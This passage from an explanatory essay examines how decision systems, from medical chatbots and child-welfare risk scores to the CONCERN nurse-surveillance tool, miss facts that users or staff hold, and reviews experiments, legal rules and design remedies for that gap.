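A person who asks a chatbot for advice also supplies most of the facts. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, gives the example of someone who types only that they feel dizzy. They need emergency care if one side of their body is also weak, but may only need to eat something if they skipped a meal and quickly recovered. Until the user mentions one of these facts, the chatbot has no basis for choosing between the two recommendations, and if it gives a long answer covering every possibility, the user may miss the one question that matters.

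*CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a doctor or other provider.

In an experiment reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some people used one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

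Part of the problem was that people left out information. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues examined, 16 began with only some of the relevant details. One participant, given a description that pointed to gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed.

Incomplete messages can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations. Many users had therefore seen a correct answer and left it out of their own. The participants were also acting out a written case, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or be too frightened to describe them well. The models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what chatbots can do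 now.

The omissions have less to do with the model. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, notes that patients often leave details out of their first message because they don't know which ones matter. In one pattern, a user asks how to lower a lab value and only later mentions that a clinician has said it is genetic and can't be changed. People can be aware of this danger and still not know how to avoid it. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 people who used chatbots for health information worried about leaving out something important.

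Bean's study isn't yet evidence of crowding out, because participants had all the facts in front of them and nobody measured whether those with a chatbot looked for fewer facts than those with a search engine. The harm would come if patients used a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor. A doctor who hears about stomach pain asks where it hurts, so the patient doesn't need to know that the location matters. If the chatbot doesn't ask, a patient who accepts its first answer may never learn that they left out something relevant.

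## Telling users what a system cannot see

Screeners and doctors, like patients using a chatbot, often can't tell what the software is missing. Many systems give them a confidence score, such as "95% sure", but the score doesn't show what is missing.

### What a confidence score leaves out

A confidence score describes how uncertain the outcome is given the recorded factors. Suppose a shop's software forecasts sales of 100 folding chairs next week, give or take 10. Sales fell within its range in 49 of the past 50 weeks, and the exception was the week of a music festival. Despite that excellent record, the forecast will fail again at the next festival, and its range will be just as narrow that week, because the software has no record of festivals. Only the manager, who has seen the posters, can know that the range doesn't apply.

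In an experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people's odds of relying on an AI were about 3.4 times as high when it showed high rather than low confidence. High confidence also reduced their mental effort. Relying on the AI more and thinking less is sensible if the confidence score covers everything relevant, but in a festival week the manager should rely on it less and think harder.

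Even a calibrated confidence score can mislead a rational person. A score is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it rates at 20% turn out to be seriously ill. A doctor might worry about a few patients because of how they look. Some of them have reassuring records, so they must look ill for a reason that isn't on file. The model puts their risk at 10%, but 40% are seriously ill. The others look ill for reasons the model includes. It puts their risk at 20%, and 25% are seriously ill. The model can still be calibrated across all patients, because few patients look this ill. But among those who worry the doctor, the patients with the lower score are more likely to be seriously ill.

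*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of payoffs, there are situations in which a rational person can never make the best decisions from calibrated scores. One remedy is to calibrate the scores separately according to how sure the person is of her own judgment. A hospital would have to ask doctors how worried they were about a patient before showing them the score. Their answers would give the system some information about what they had noticed, without requiring them to name it.

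Explanations of a score have a similar gap. An explanation usually shows which recorded factors raised or lowered the prediction, so the software computes it from the inputs and the prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that this adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. If R is that person's average payoff, then:

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

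Real people can't digest hundreds of inputs, so an explanation might still help them use the information already on file. But the evidence for this is weak. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found that the explanations didn't significantly improve decisions.

### Four kinds of signal

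A designer could tell users about the gaps more directly:

| Signal | Example at a hotline | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factors the system uses | "This score uses criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare." | Missing factors that the screener doesn't think of |
| Relevant factors it doesn't use | "This score takes no account of visitors to the home." | Missing factors that the designer didn't think of |
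| Warning about an unusual case | "The training data contained few families like this one." | Cases that are unusual only in unrecorded ways |
| Question to the user | "Did the caller mention anyone else who spends time with the child?" | Anything the question doesn't cover |

A list of the factors the system uses is the easiest to write, because the designer can copy it from the model. The user then has to think of what is missing, and even experienced mechanics did that badly when causes were left out of a fault tree. A list of relevant factors that the system doesn't use spares the user this work, but the designer has to guess which ones matter. Holstein and colleagues point out that nobody can easily check the guess, because data that leave out a factor can't be used to test whether it adds anything to the recorded ones.

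A system warns that a case is unusual by comparing its recorded factors with the training data. It might flag a family with 11 children if the model had learned from few families that large. It would not flag Meehl's cinema-goer with the broken leg, whose recorded factors are ordinary. So these warnings can identify cases where the estimate from the recorded factors is unreliable, but not cases where those factors leave out something decisive. A warning also helps only if people adjust the prediction enough in response. *Warnings and Endorsements* starts from the hypothesis that people adjust an AI's prediction by similar amounts in ordinary and unusual cases, when they should adjust it more in the unusual ones.

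A question is the only one of the four that prompts the user to seek new information. A screener who would never have thought of a visiting relative can ask about one while the caller is still on the line. But each question takes time and is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision.

### Twenty-four houses

Holstein and colleagues tested what happens when people learn exactly which factors a model lacks. They recruited 664 people in the United States, partly through Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors. Each participant predicted the sale prices of 24 real houses in an unnamed town. For each house, participants saw eight facts and a model's prediction. They learned the actual price after each of the first 12 predictions, which were training, but not after the last 12, which were the test. Everyone earned $6, and the most accurate tenth earned another $6.

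The researchers hid three of the eight facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, a rating of the materials and finish, and the type of heating. This lowered the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. They chose the houses so that the hidden facts would have raised the model's prediction for half and lowered it for the other half. Otherwise, participants might have succeeded by always guessing higher than the model.

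One group heard nothing about the hidden facts. Another read about them once, before the first house. A third group read the same introduction and then saw the three facts highlighted in yellow for every house, with a reminder that the model didn't have them.

The reminders changed how people reached their answers. Holstein and colleagues tried to reconstruct each prediction from the model's prediction and the three hidden facts. With reminders, the error in these reconstructions fell to almost half, so people evidently combined the two sources more. This change came entirely from the 172 participants who had browsed homes online a lot. Without reminders, many of them seem to have relied on their own reading of all eight facts. One ignored the model's predictions "especially since they were missing information". Among the other 492 participants, reminders somewhat increased the use of the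 materials rating, the most informative of the hidden facts.

The extra mixing did not make people detectably more accurate:

| Group | How much closer to the sale price than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| No information about hidden facts | $17,466 |
| Introduction only | $15,560 |
| Introduction and reminders | $20,226 |

All three groups easily beat the model. The group with reminders did about $2,800 better than the group that was told nothing. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

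The introduction on its own made less experienced participants slightly less accurate, though the effect only just reached statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the introduction lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to correct its predictions. Someone who remembers only that the model lacks something has reason to doubt all its predictions, but no reason to raise or lower any particular one. Naming the missing facts beside each house seems to have prevented this.

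One participant who saw the reminders described a good method. They assumed that the model had treated the unknown facts as average, then moved its prediction up or down depending on how the actual house differed. This is nearly right, but the relevant average is the one for similar houses. In a simple case, the correct adjustment for bathrooms is:

adjustment = value of one bathroom × (actual number − number expected from the recorded facts)

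Suppose a second bathroom adds $15,000 to a house's price, and a model estimates prices from age but not from the number of bathrooms. If new houses in the town usually have two bathrooms, the estimate for a new house with two needs no adjustment, because the model has learned that new houses sell for more, partly because of their bathrooms. If houses from the 1920s average 1.2 bathrooms, the estimate for one with two should be $12,000 higher. A person who adds money for the second bathroom in both houses counts it twice in the new one.

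Heating type shows how easily this could happen. It predicts prices well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the model's other inputs already carried most of the same information. In the training rounds, less experienced participants who knew that the model lacked heating type tried to use it. They had stopped doing so by the time of the test, presumably because the feedback showed that it didn't help. A screener who rarely gets feedback could keep making that mistake for years.

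### Telling people when to depart from the algorithm

Disclosure worked better in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In the first experiment, people tended to mix their own prediction with an algorithm's in fixed proportions. In the second, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which factors the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. People didn't need to know how the algorithm combined those factors. In the third, the researchers went beyond disclosure and steered people away from averaging and toward departing from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. Error fell by 34%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much this guidance adds to disclosure.

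*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* attributes the benefit of disclosure to people becoming better at judging when their private information justifies departing from the algorithm's prediction. The shop manager's forecasts show why an instruction might help further. She predicts 120 in a festival week and 90 in an ordinary week, while the algorithm predicts 100 in both.

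| What the manager does | Festival week (best prediction 130) | Ordinary week (best prediction 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes evenly every week | 110 | 95 |
| Chooses the best mix for each week | 120 | 100 |
| Starts from the algorithm and adds only the festival | 130 | 100 |

If she learns that the algorithm has no information about festivals, she can use her own prediction in festival weeks and the algorithm's in the others. That is a big improvement, but her festival predictions still include her own mistake in reading the sales records. She can avoid that mistake by starting from the algorithm's figure.

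The conflict with the house-price experiment probably has several causes. The simplest is that Holstein's participants had less to gain from being told about the model's gaps. They had only eight facts to scan and received 12 rounds of feedback, and even those who weren't told learned to use the bathrooms and the materials rating. At the end of the study, 80% of all participants mentioned using at least one fact hidden from the model. In Balakrishnan's forecasting task, mixing in fixed proportions had led to large errors, so disclosure had more to correct.

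The two tasks also differed in whether people had to vary their reliance on the algorithm. The same three facts were missing for every house, so a person could learn one method and use it throughout. In the forecasting task, private information was valuable for some products and not for others, so people had to change how much they relied on the algorithm from one product to the next. A list of the algorithm's inputs helps them do that. Hotline calls are more like the products, since most callers repeat what is on file and a few mention something new. But the heating example suggests that disclosure could backfire where unrecorded factors overlap heavily with recorded ones, as they often do in child welfare. An experiment that varied the overlap and the amount of feedback could test these explanations.

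Telling users to depart from the algorithm only when they have information it lacks assumes that the algorithm reads the recorded factors correctly. When a fault gave Allegheny's screeners the wrong scores, some of them may have noticed because the scores didn't fit the records on their screens. A screener who followed the instruction strictly would have accepted the wrong score, since everything that contradicted it was already on file.

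### Allowing for a flawed model

Another approach is to include the chance of a gap in the probability itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing this. They were writing about possible catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact or an accident at a particle accelerator. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let E be the event and S the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

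P(E) = P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not-S) × P(not-S)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, much as a frame-up mattered more than a coincidence in Tribe's murder case.

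The same formula works for a hotline. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has used incomplete records or another family's records, and that the risk to the child would then be 30%:

| Risk according to the model | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 39.5% |

The correction multiplies the lowest figure by 16 and hardly changes the highest. A screener who accepts the correction would find very low scores less reassuring but would treat middling scores as before.

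No correction is needed if the model's 2% comes from counting what happened to past families with the same score, because some of those families also had incomplete records and unrecorded problems. The 2% already reflects those problems, and a further allowance would count them twice. The formula is more useful when a county borrows a model from elsewhere, when its record-keeping has changed, or when selective labels have hidden many bad outcomes. Even then, it corrects only the average, so the screener can't use it to identify which family has a dangerous visitor.

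The chance that an argument is flawed is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on a second argument, which could also be wrong. Ord and colleagues use track records instead. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws must be higher. They also cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2% of drug doses were wrong, even though the staff had every reason to be careful.

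Such rates describe papers or prescriptions in general and say little about a particular model. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately whether the underlying theory is adequate (T), whether the model built on it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

P(S) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A missing factor is usually a failure of M. An auditor can check for calculation mistakes by redoing the sums, but the historical record of missing factors includes only those that someone eventually discovered. The other unknown in the formula, P(E | not-S), is usually even harder to estimate, because it requires judging how dangerous a situation is if the model has missed something unspecified.

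A second argument reduces the problem if it is independent of the first, because the two are less likely to both be flawed than either is alone. A phone call to the child's teacher would be more independent than another model trained on the same county records, which would have most of the same gaps as the first.

### Whether language models notice what is missing

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can ask for the information it lacks. To do this well, it has to notice the gap, hold back its answer, and make good use of the reply.

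In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models with AbstentionBench, a set of questions, many with no good direct answer, some because a necessary fact is missing. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. QuestBench, which Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang published the same year, tested whether models could choose the one question that would make a problem solvable. Leading models did well on school-level math but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems.

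A model can notice a gap and answer anyway, so *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores separately whether the response identifies a missing condition and whether the model declines to answer, including by asking for clarification. Training can narrow the gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain more often on underspecified tasks when trained with rewards for efficient reasoning. The loss that Kirichenko and colleagues found may therefore come from how developers trained the models to reason rather than from reasoning itself.

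*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with publicly available weights, partly using 423 conversations in which the user reveals the necessary facts over several turns. The models routinely answered too soon. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could often detect that a question was unanswerable. Probes trained on one set of math problems scored between 0.77 and 0.97 on other sets with missing information, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal activity therefore contained some usable information about the gap even when they went ahead and answered.

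Kamiński and colleagues then used a probe to decide when a model should stop and ask a simulated user for clarification. The probe worked nearly as well as telling the system exactly which turns lacked information, but across four models it didn't reliably beat letting them answer as usual. Most of the remaining problem was that the models made poor use of the clarification.

Many of these tests use questions that nobody could answer without the missing fact, such as how many apples Tom has left when the problem never says how many he started with. Requests for advice are seldom like that. If someone types only that they feel dizzy, a chatbot can give an answer reasonable for dizzy people in general, and no contradiction or obvious gap in the message shows that another symptom would change the answer. A model could get a perfect score on problems like the one about Tom's apples and still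 not ask about that symptom.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on written instructions. Article 13 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, to give instructions for use to the organizations that deploy the systems. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy, and, when appropriate, the specifications for its input data. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

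Specifications for input data come close to a list of the factors the system uses. Neither article explicitly requires a list of relevant factors that the system lacks. However, a provider who knows that a missing factor often makes the system wrong would arguably have to mention it as a foreseeable circumstance. The instructions also go to the organization, which might pass them on to staff only once, in training. Those staff would be much like the participants who read about the hidden facts before the first house and got no reminder afterward.

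As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the part of the Act containing both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

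In the United States, disclosure helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical decision support as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals, but only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images, such as X-rays, can't qualify.

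The FDA issued guidance in 2022 on how it interprets the exemption, and revised it in January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and revising it can't change the test in the statute. The 2022 version recommends that developers describe in plain language which inputs the software needs, how its logic works and what data it is based on. It also recommends that the software alert the professional when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

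Such an alert works when a field is blank. If nobody has entered a bleeding patient's blood pressure, a program that calculates the Glasgow-Blatchford score can flag the missing value. But the score has no field for blood thinners, so the program would treat the record as complete even without that information.

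## Ways to keep weight for unrecorded judgment

If a doctor knows that a bleeding patient takes blood thinners but the software has no record of it, she needs a way to give that fact the right weight, not an alert about the missing field. Her hospital can change what it asks her for, when she sees the software's answer, or who makes the final decision.

### Asking only for the adjustment

A firm that wants to use a manager's knowledge usually asks her for a full forecast and combines it with the software's. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, proposed asking her instead how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information she has that the algorithm doesn't use. Her answer then becomes another input to the algorithm, so she doesn't have to combine the two forecasts herself.

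The argument for this question rests on random error. Suppose the sales records support a forecast of 100 folding chairs, and the coming festival justifies adding v. The manager makes one error in reading the records, e, and another in judging the festival, u. Her two possible answers are:

full forecast = 100 + v + e + u

adjustment = v + u

The software can subtract its own 100 from her full forecast, but that leaves v + e + u, and it can't separate the festival from her misreading of the records. If she always reads the records 10 too low, the software can learn this from past weeks and correct for it, but it can't correct an error that varies randomly from week to week. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the adjustment question's advantage comes from this random error and disappears if the forecaster is perfectly consistent.

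A simplified calculation gives an idea of the sizes. Suppose her private information typically justifies moving the forecast by 30 chairs, up or down, which is a variance of 900. If the software gives her answer the best fixed weight, the average squared error that remains is 900n / (900 + n), where n is the variance of the random error in her answer:

| Typical random error in reading the records | Typical random error in judging private information | Error left after a full forecast | Error left after an adjustment |
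|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 chairs | 90 | 90 |
| 20 chairs | 10 chairs | 321 | 90 |
| 20 chairs | 30 chairs | 532 | 450 |

Without her, the remaining error would be 900. In the last row, she judges events like festivals so badly that the choice of question matters much less. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and their experiments with students and paid online workers supported these predictions. The experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that steered people away from averaging is also consistent with them, although its participants applied the adjustment themselves.

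This method depends on feature disclosure, because the manager has to know what the algorithm already uses. If last year's festival is in the sales data, her 30 extra chairs may count it twice. She also has to express her judgment as a number. A merchant can say "30 more chairs", but a screener who dislikes the sound of a voice may not know whether that should change a score on a 20-point scale by one point or six. Some people also have a reason to bias the number, such as a sales manager who earns a bonus for beating the forecast. The software can learn to discount her adjustments, but only where the actual sales later become known.

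### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A simple way to protect someone's judgment is to have them write it down before they see the AI's. In an experiment on pretrial risk, this procedure produced the most accurate human predictions of any the researchers tried. But Noti and Chen (2022) later reanalyzed the data in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* and found that the person's first estimate had been more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time. In about a third of those cases, the person made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's.

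A stricter method also stops the person from combining their own judgment with the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule called the "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

Let p be a person's accuracy and a the AI's. If everyone makes mistakes independently, the rule's accuracy is:

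p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the person is right, and in the third, only the AI, so the tie-breaker has to be right as well. For ordinary advice, let h be how often people accept correct advice that contradicts them, and f how often they accept wrong advice. The accuracy is then:

p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × a × h

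Berger and colleagues found that people accepted only 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and rejected 80% of the wrong advice, so f is 20%. The middle column below shows the formulas' results at these rates for people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% | 70% |
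| AI alone | 80% | 80% |
| One person with AI advice | 75% | 75% |
| Separate judgments and a tie-breaker | 83% | 80% |

The last column is more realistic, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. The tie-breakers in the data rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. If both people are right on only 47% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the rule still beats advice by about five points, but it no longer beats the AI alone.

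Berger and colleagues found something close to this. They reused more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people from earlier studies, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with every possible pair of people who had judged it unaided. The rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, which is expensive if the tie-breakers are dermatologists. Where unaided people did barely better than chance, as with fake hotel reviews, the rule was sometimes less accurate than advice that came with an explanation.

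The rule beat advice by 10.4 points when the AI was right but did 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. It won overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. For unrecorded factors, the cases where the AI was wrong matter more than the average, because a decisive unrecorded fact can make the AI wrong and a vote is unlikely to correct the error. If a caller mentions a dangerous relative, the first screener will want an investigation, but the model may not recommend one. A tie-breaker who has only the file will probably side with the model. The county could let the tie-breaker hear a recording of the call but not the first screener's opinion. That would pass on the fact while keeping the second judgment independent of the first.

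Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain why overlapping mistakes are such a problem for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. Let γ be the most that the person's and the AI's errors might vary together, and δ the least that the AI's answers might vary with the truth. In their basic model, the person can be sure of gaining from the AI only if:

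γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is error)

A person who makes few errors can gain little from an AI that makes the same ones. Byun and Wilder compared people with language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that both tended to err in the same direction. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

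### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen left the final answer to the person but showed the algorithm's advice only some of the time. In their experiment, people estimated how likely a defendant was to break the terms of pretrial release. A second program, which Noti and Chen had trained on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, then compared the person's estimate with the algorithm's and predicted which was closer to the truth. It showed the algorithm's estimate only when it predicted that doing so would help.

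They tested it with 1,096 online workers, who each judged 50 defendants. In the table, the accuracy score is 1 minus the average squared error, so 1 is perfect. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. People "wrongly feared" a defendant if they put the risk above 30% and the defendant kept to the terms. They "wrongly trusted" a defendant if they put the risk at 30% or lower and the defendant broke the terms.

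| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | Wrongly feared, among those who kept the terms | Wrongly trusted, among those who broke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the program chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than theirs | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The program showed advice for 37% of defendants and did slightly better than constant advice. The last row is an upper limit that no real program could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome. The error columns show that people with selective advice wrongly expected far fewer defendants to break the terms, but wrongly trusted just over half of those who did. A court that cared mainly about the second kind of error might prefer to give no advice.

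People also moved 81% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate if the program chose when to show it, but only 32% if they saw an estimate every time. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". People who always saw the algorithm's estimates also began to imitate them in their own first estimates. Unaided, people put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5% of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so, while those who received selective advice continued.

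That is useful evidence that giving people less advice can preserve a human strength. But the participants had only a written description of each defendant, so their strength was in using recorded factors better. The method could backfire when people have real private information. Suppose a screener rates a family at 18 because of something she heard, but the score based on the records is 4. A program given only the records and those two numbers would treat her rating as a mistake and show her the 4. Because of the scarcity effect, she would probably take it seriously.

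### Handing over the whole case

An organization can avoid mixing human and machine judgments by giving each case to either the person or the machine. The radiology calculation described earlier did this, and Alur and colleagues reserve human judgment for cases that look the same to the algorithm. Both methods assume that the person wants what the organization wants.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) drops that assumption. One of its examples is a social worker who knows things the algorithm doesn't but investigates too rarely because each investigation takes effort. Xu proves that an employer gains from letting him decide only if two conditions hold: his information could lead him either to investigate or not, and she would agree with his choice each time if she knew what he knew.

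Suppose a county considers missing a child in danger four times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. It should then investigate whenever the chance of danger is above 20%, but the social worker investigates only when it is above 40%. A score gives each of 100 families a 30% chance of danger, and the worker has heard something about each of them. In the table, a needless investigation counts as 1 and a missed child as 4, so lower totals are better.

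| What he knows about the 100 families | County investigates them all | Worker decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50 are really at 10% and 50 at 50% | 70 | 45 |
| 20 are really at 10% and 80 at 35% | 70 | 120 |

In the first row, he closes the safer cases and investigates the others, as the county would have done with his knowledge. In the second, he closes every case, including 80 that the county would have wanted to investigate. His information is genuine in both rows, but in the second it isn't strong enough to overcome the difference in aims, so the county does better to ignore it.

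So always leaving the final decision to a person can make decisions worse than having no person involved. Xu also proves that the most accurate score isn't always the best one to provide. A more accurate score can move some families to a level where the worker's information would no longer lead him to the choice the county wants. The county then has to decide those cases itself, without what he knows about them.

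The theory requires the county to know the worker's threshold and how good his information is. Xu says measuring these is still to be done. The study of bail judges showed how hard it is to tell the few who use private information well from the many who don't, and a county with 30 screeners has much less data.

### Worry as a reason to act

Some hospitals let nurses' intuition trigger action without asking them to justify it. If a patient seems to be getting worse, ward staff can call a rapid response team, which brings intensive care skills to the bedside. The usual triggers are measurements such as a fast pulse. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on adding "worry or concern" to the list, because nurses often notice a decline before routine measurements reveal it. Many early warning tools now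 include it. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reports that nurses use it to get help when the other signs look normal, although it isn't always clear what counts as worry.

A nurse can rate how worried she is without finding a defensible reason, which avoids the risk seen in the jam experiment, where writing down reasons seemed to change people's opinions. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards rate their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift and whenever it changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

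There were only 169 outcome events in all those shifts, so even a very good signal will produce many false alarms. Suppose nurses were worried before 80% of the events and on 5% of the other shifts. They would be right about 135 times and wrong about 1,550 times, or right about once in 12. That may be acceptable if a false alarm takes only a ten-minute visit. But a team that keeps finding healthy patients may start to treat the nurse's calls as a nuisance, and she may stop making them.

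It's harder to show that acting on worry saves patients. In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) looked back at patients for whom a nurse's worry had brought a team, and at which patients needed intensive care. A retrospective study like this can't establish what would have happened if nobody had called the team. Worry may also partly reflect measurements already in the chart, since nurses take the pulse themselves. The pair-swapping test for private information could check this by comparing patients with the same measurements.

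Some hospitals ask nurses for a little more detail than a bare rating. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that a checklist of worrying signs could help nurses identify surgical patients with complications, even when the patients wore wireless sensors. Often the nurse was worried because the patient had reported feeling worse. A checklist gives the doctor more information, but it again leaves out signs that nobody thought to list.

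### Reading concern from nurses' charts

A system called CONCERN infers nurses' worry about a patient from what they do, without asking them. A worried nurse tends to look in more often, take extra measurements and write comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains why such a system is needed. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a number in red or put a colored sheet at the front. Electronic records have nothing so visible, and other staff rarely read nurses' comments.

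Every hour, CONCERN turns the timing and frequency of these checks into a risk score that doctors and nurses can both see. Part of the nurse's private information becomes a recorded factor without the nurse putting it into words. If a nurse goes back to check on a patient at three in the morning because the patient looked gray, the system records the check but not the reason for it.

A year-long trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. Peter Liu's summary on the website JournalFeed reports 60,893 hospital stays and a hazard ratio for death of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), which means a patient's risk of dying at any given moment was about 36% lower in units using CONCERN. The summary in NEJM Journal Watch gives the plain rates. The other results, except for the length of stay, come from Columbia University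 Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

| Outcome | Units with CONCERN compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.55% instead of 0.95% |
| Sepsis | Risk 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | About 25% more likely |
| Length of stay | About 4% shorter |

The difference in deaths is one life for every 250 patients, a very large effect for a warning score. Columbia first announced that stays had become more than half a day shorter, but the researchers later corrected the estimate. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio for length of stay as 0.96, with an interval of 0.93 to 0.99. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, also listed cardiac arrests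 and readmissions within 30 days as outcomes, but Columbia's announcement gives no figures for either.

Yin and colleagues point out that more transfers to intensive care alongside fewer deaths may mean that staff recognized patients' decline earlier and moved them in time, although a rise in transfers would normally look like a bad result. The extra transfers also take up beds, and Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they adopt the system.

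Results from other warning systems are a reason for caution. Yin and colleagues pooled trials of predictive model scores on ordinary wards and found no clear effect on deaths (odds ratio 1.22, range 0.61 to 2.31). They left CONCERN out because its trial included intensive care units. CONCERN may do better because it draws on what nurses notice. But its trial compared it with usual care, not with a similar display based on pulse and blood pressure, so some of the benefit could come from having any hourly score that the whole team looks at.

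### When staff know that the traces count

The link between how often nurses check on a patient and how worried they are could change once they know that software is counting the checks. Columbia's announcement includes no information on whether it did.

One danger is a feedback loop, in which extra checks raise a patient's score and the higher score prompts more checks. Suppose a nurse is worried enough to make four extra checks, and the resulting score prompts two more, then one, and so on, with each round half the size of the last. She ends up making eight extra checks, and the score suggests twice her original concern, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.

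Managers could weaken the signal without meaning to. If a hospital requires hourly checks for every patient, the records of worried nurses will look much like those of calm ones. On a short-staffed night, a nurse may be too busy to go back to a patient she is worried about, and the score will fall when she is least able to watch the patient.

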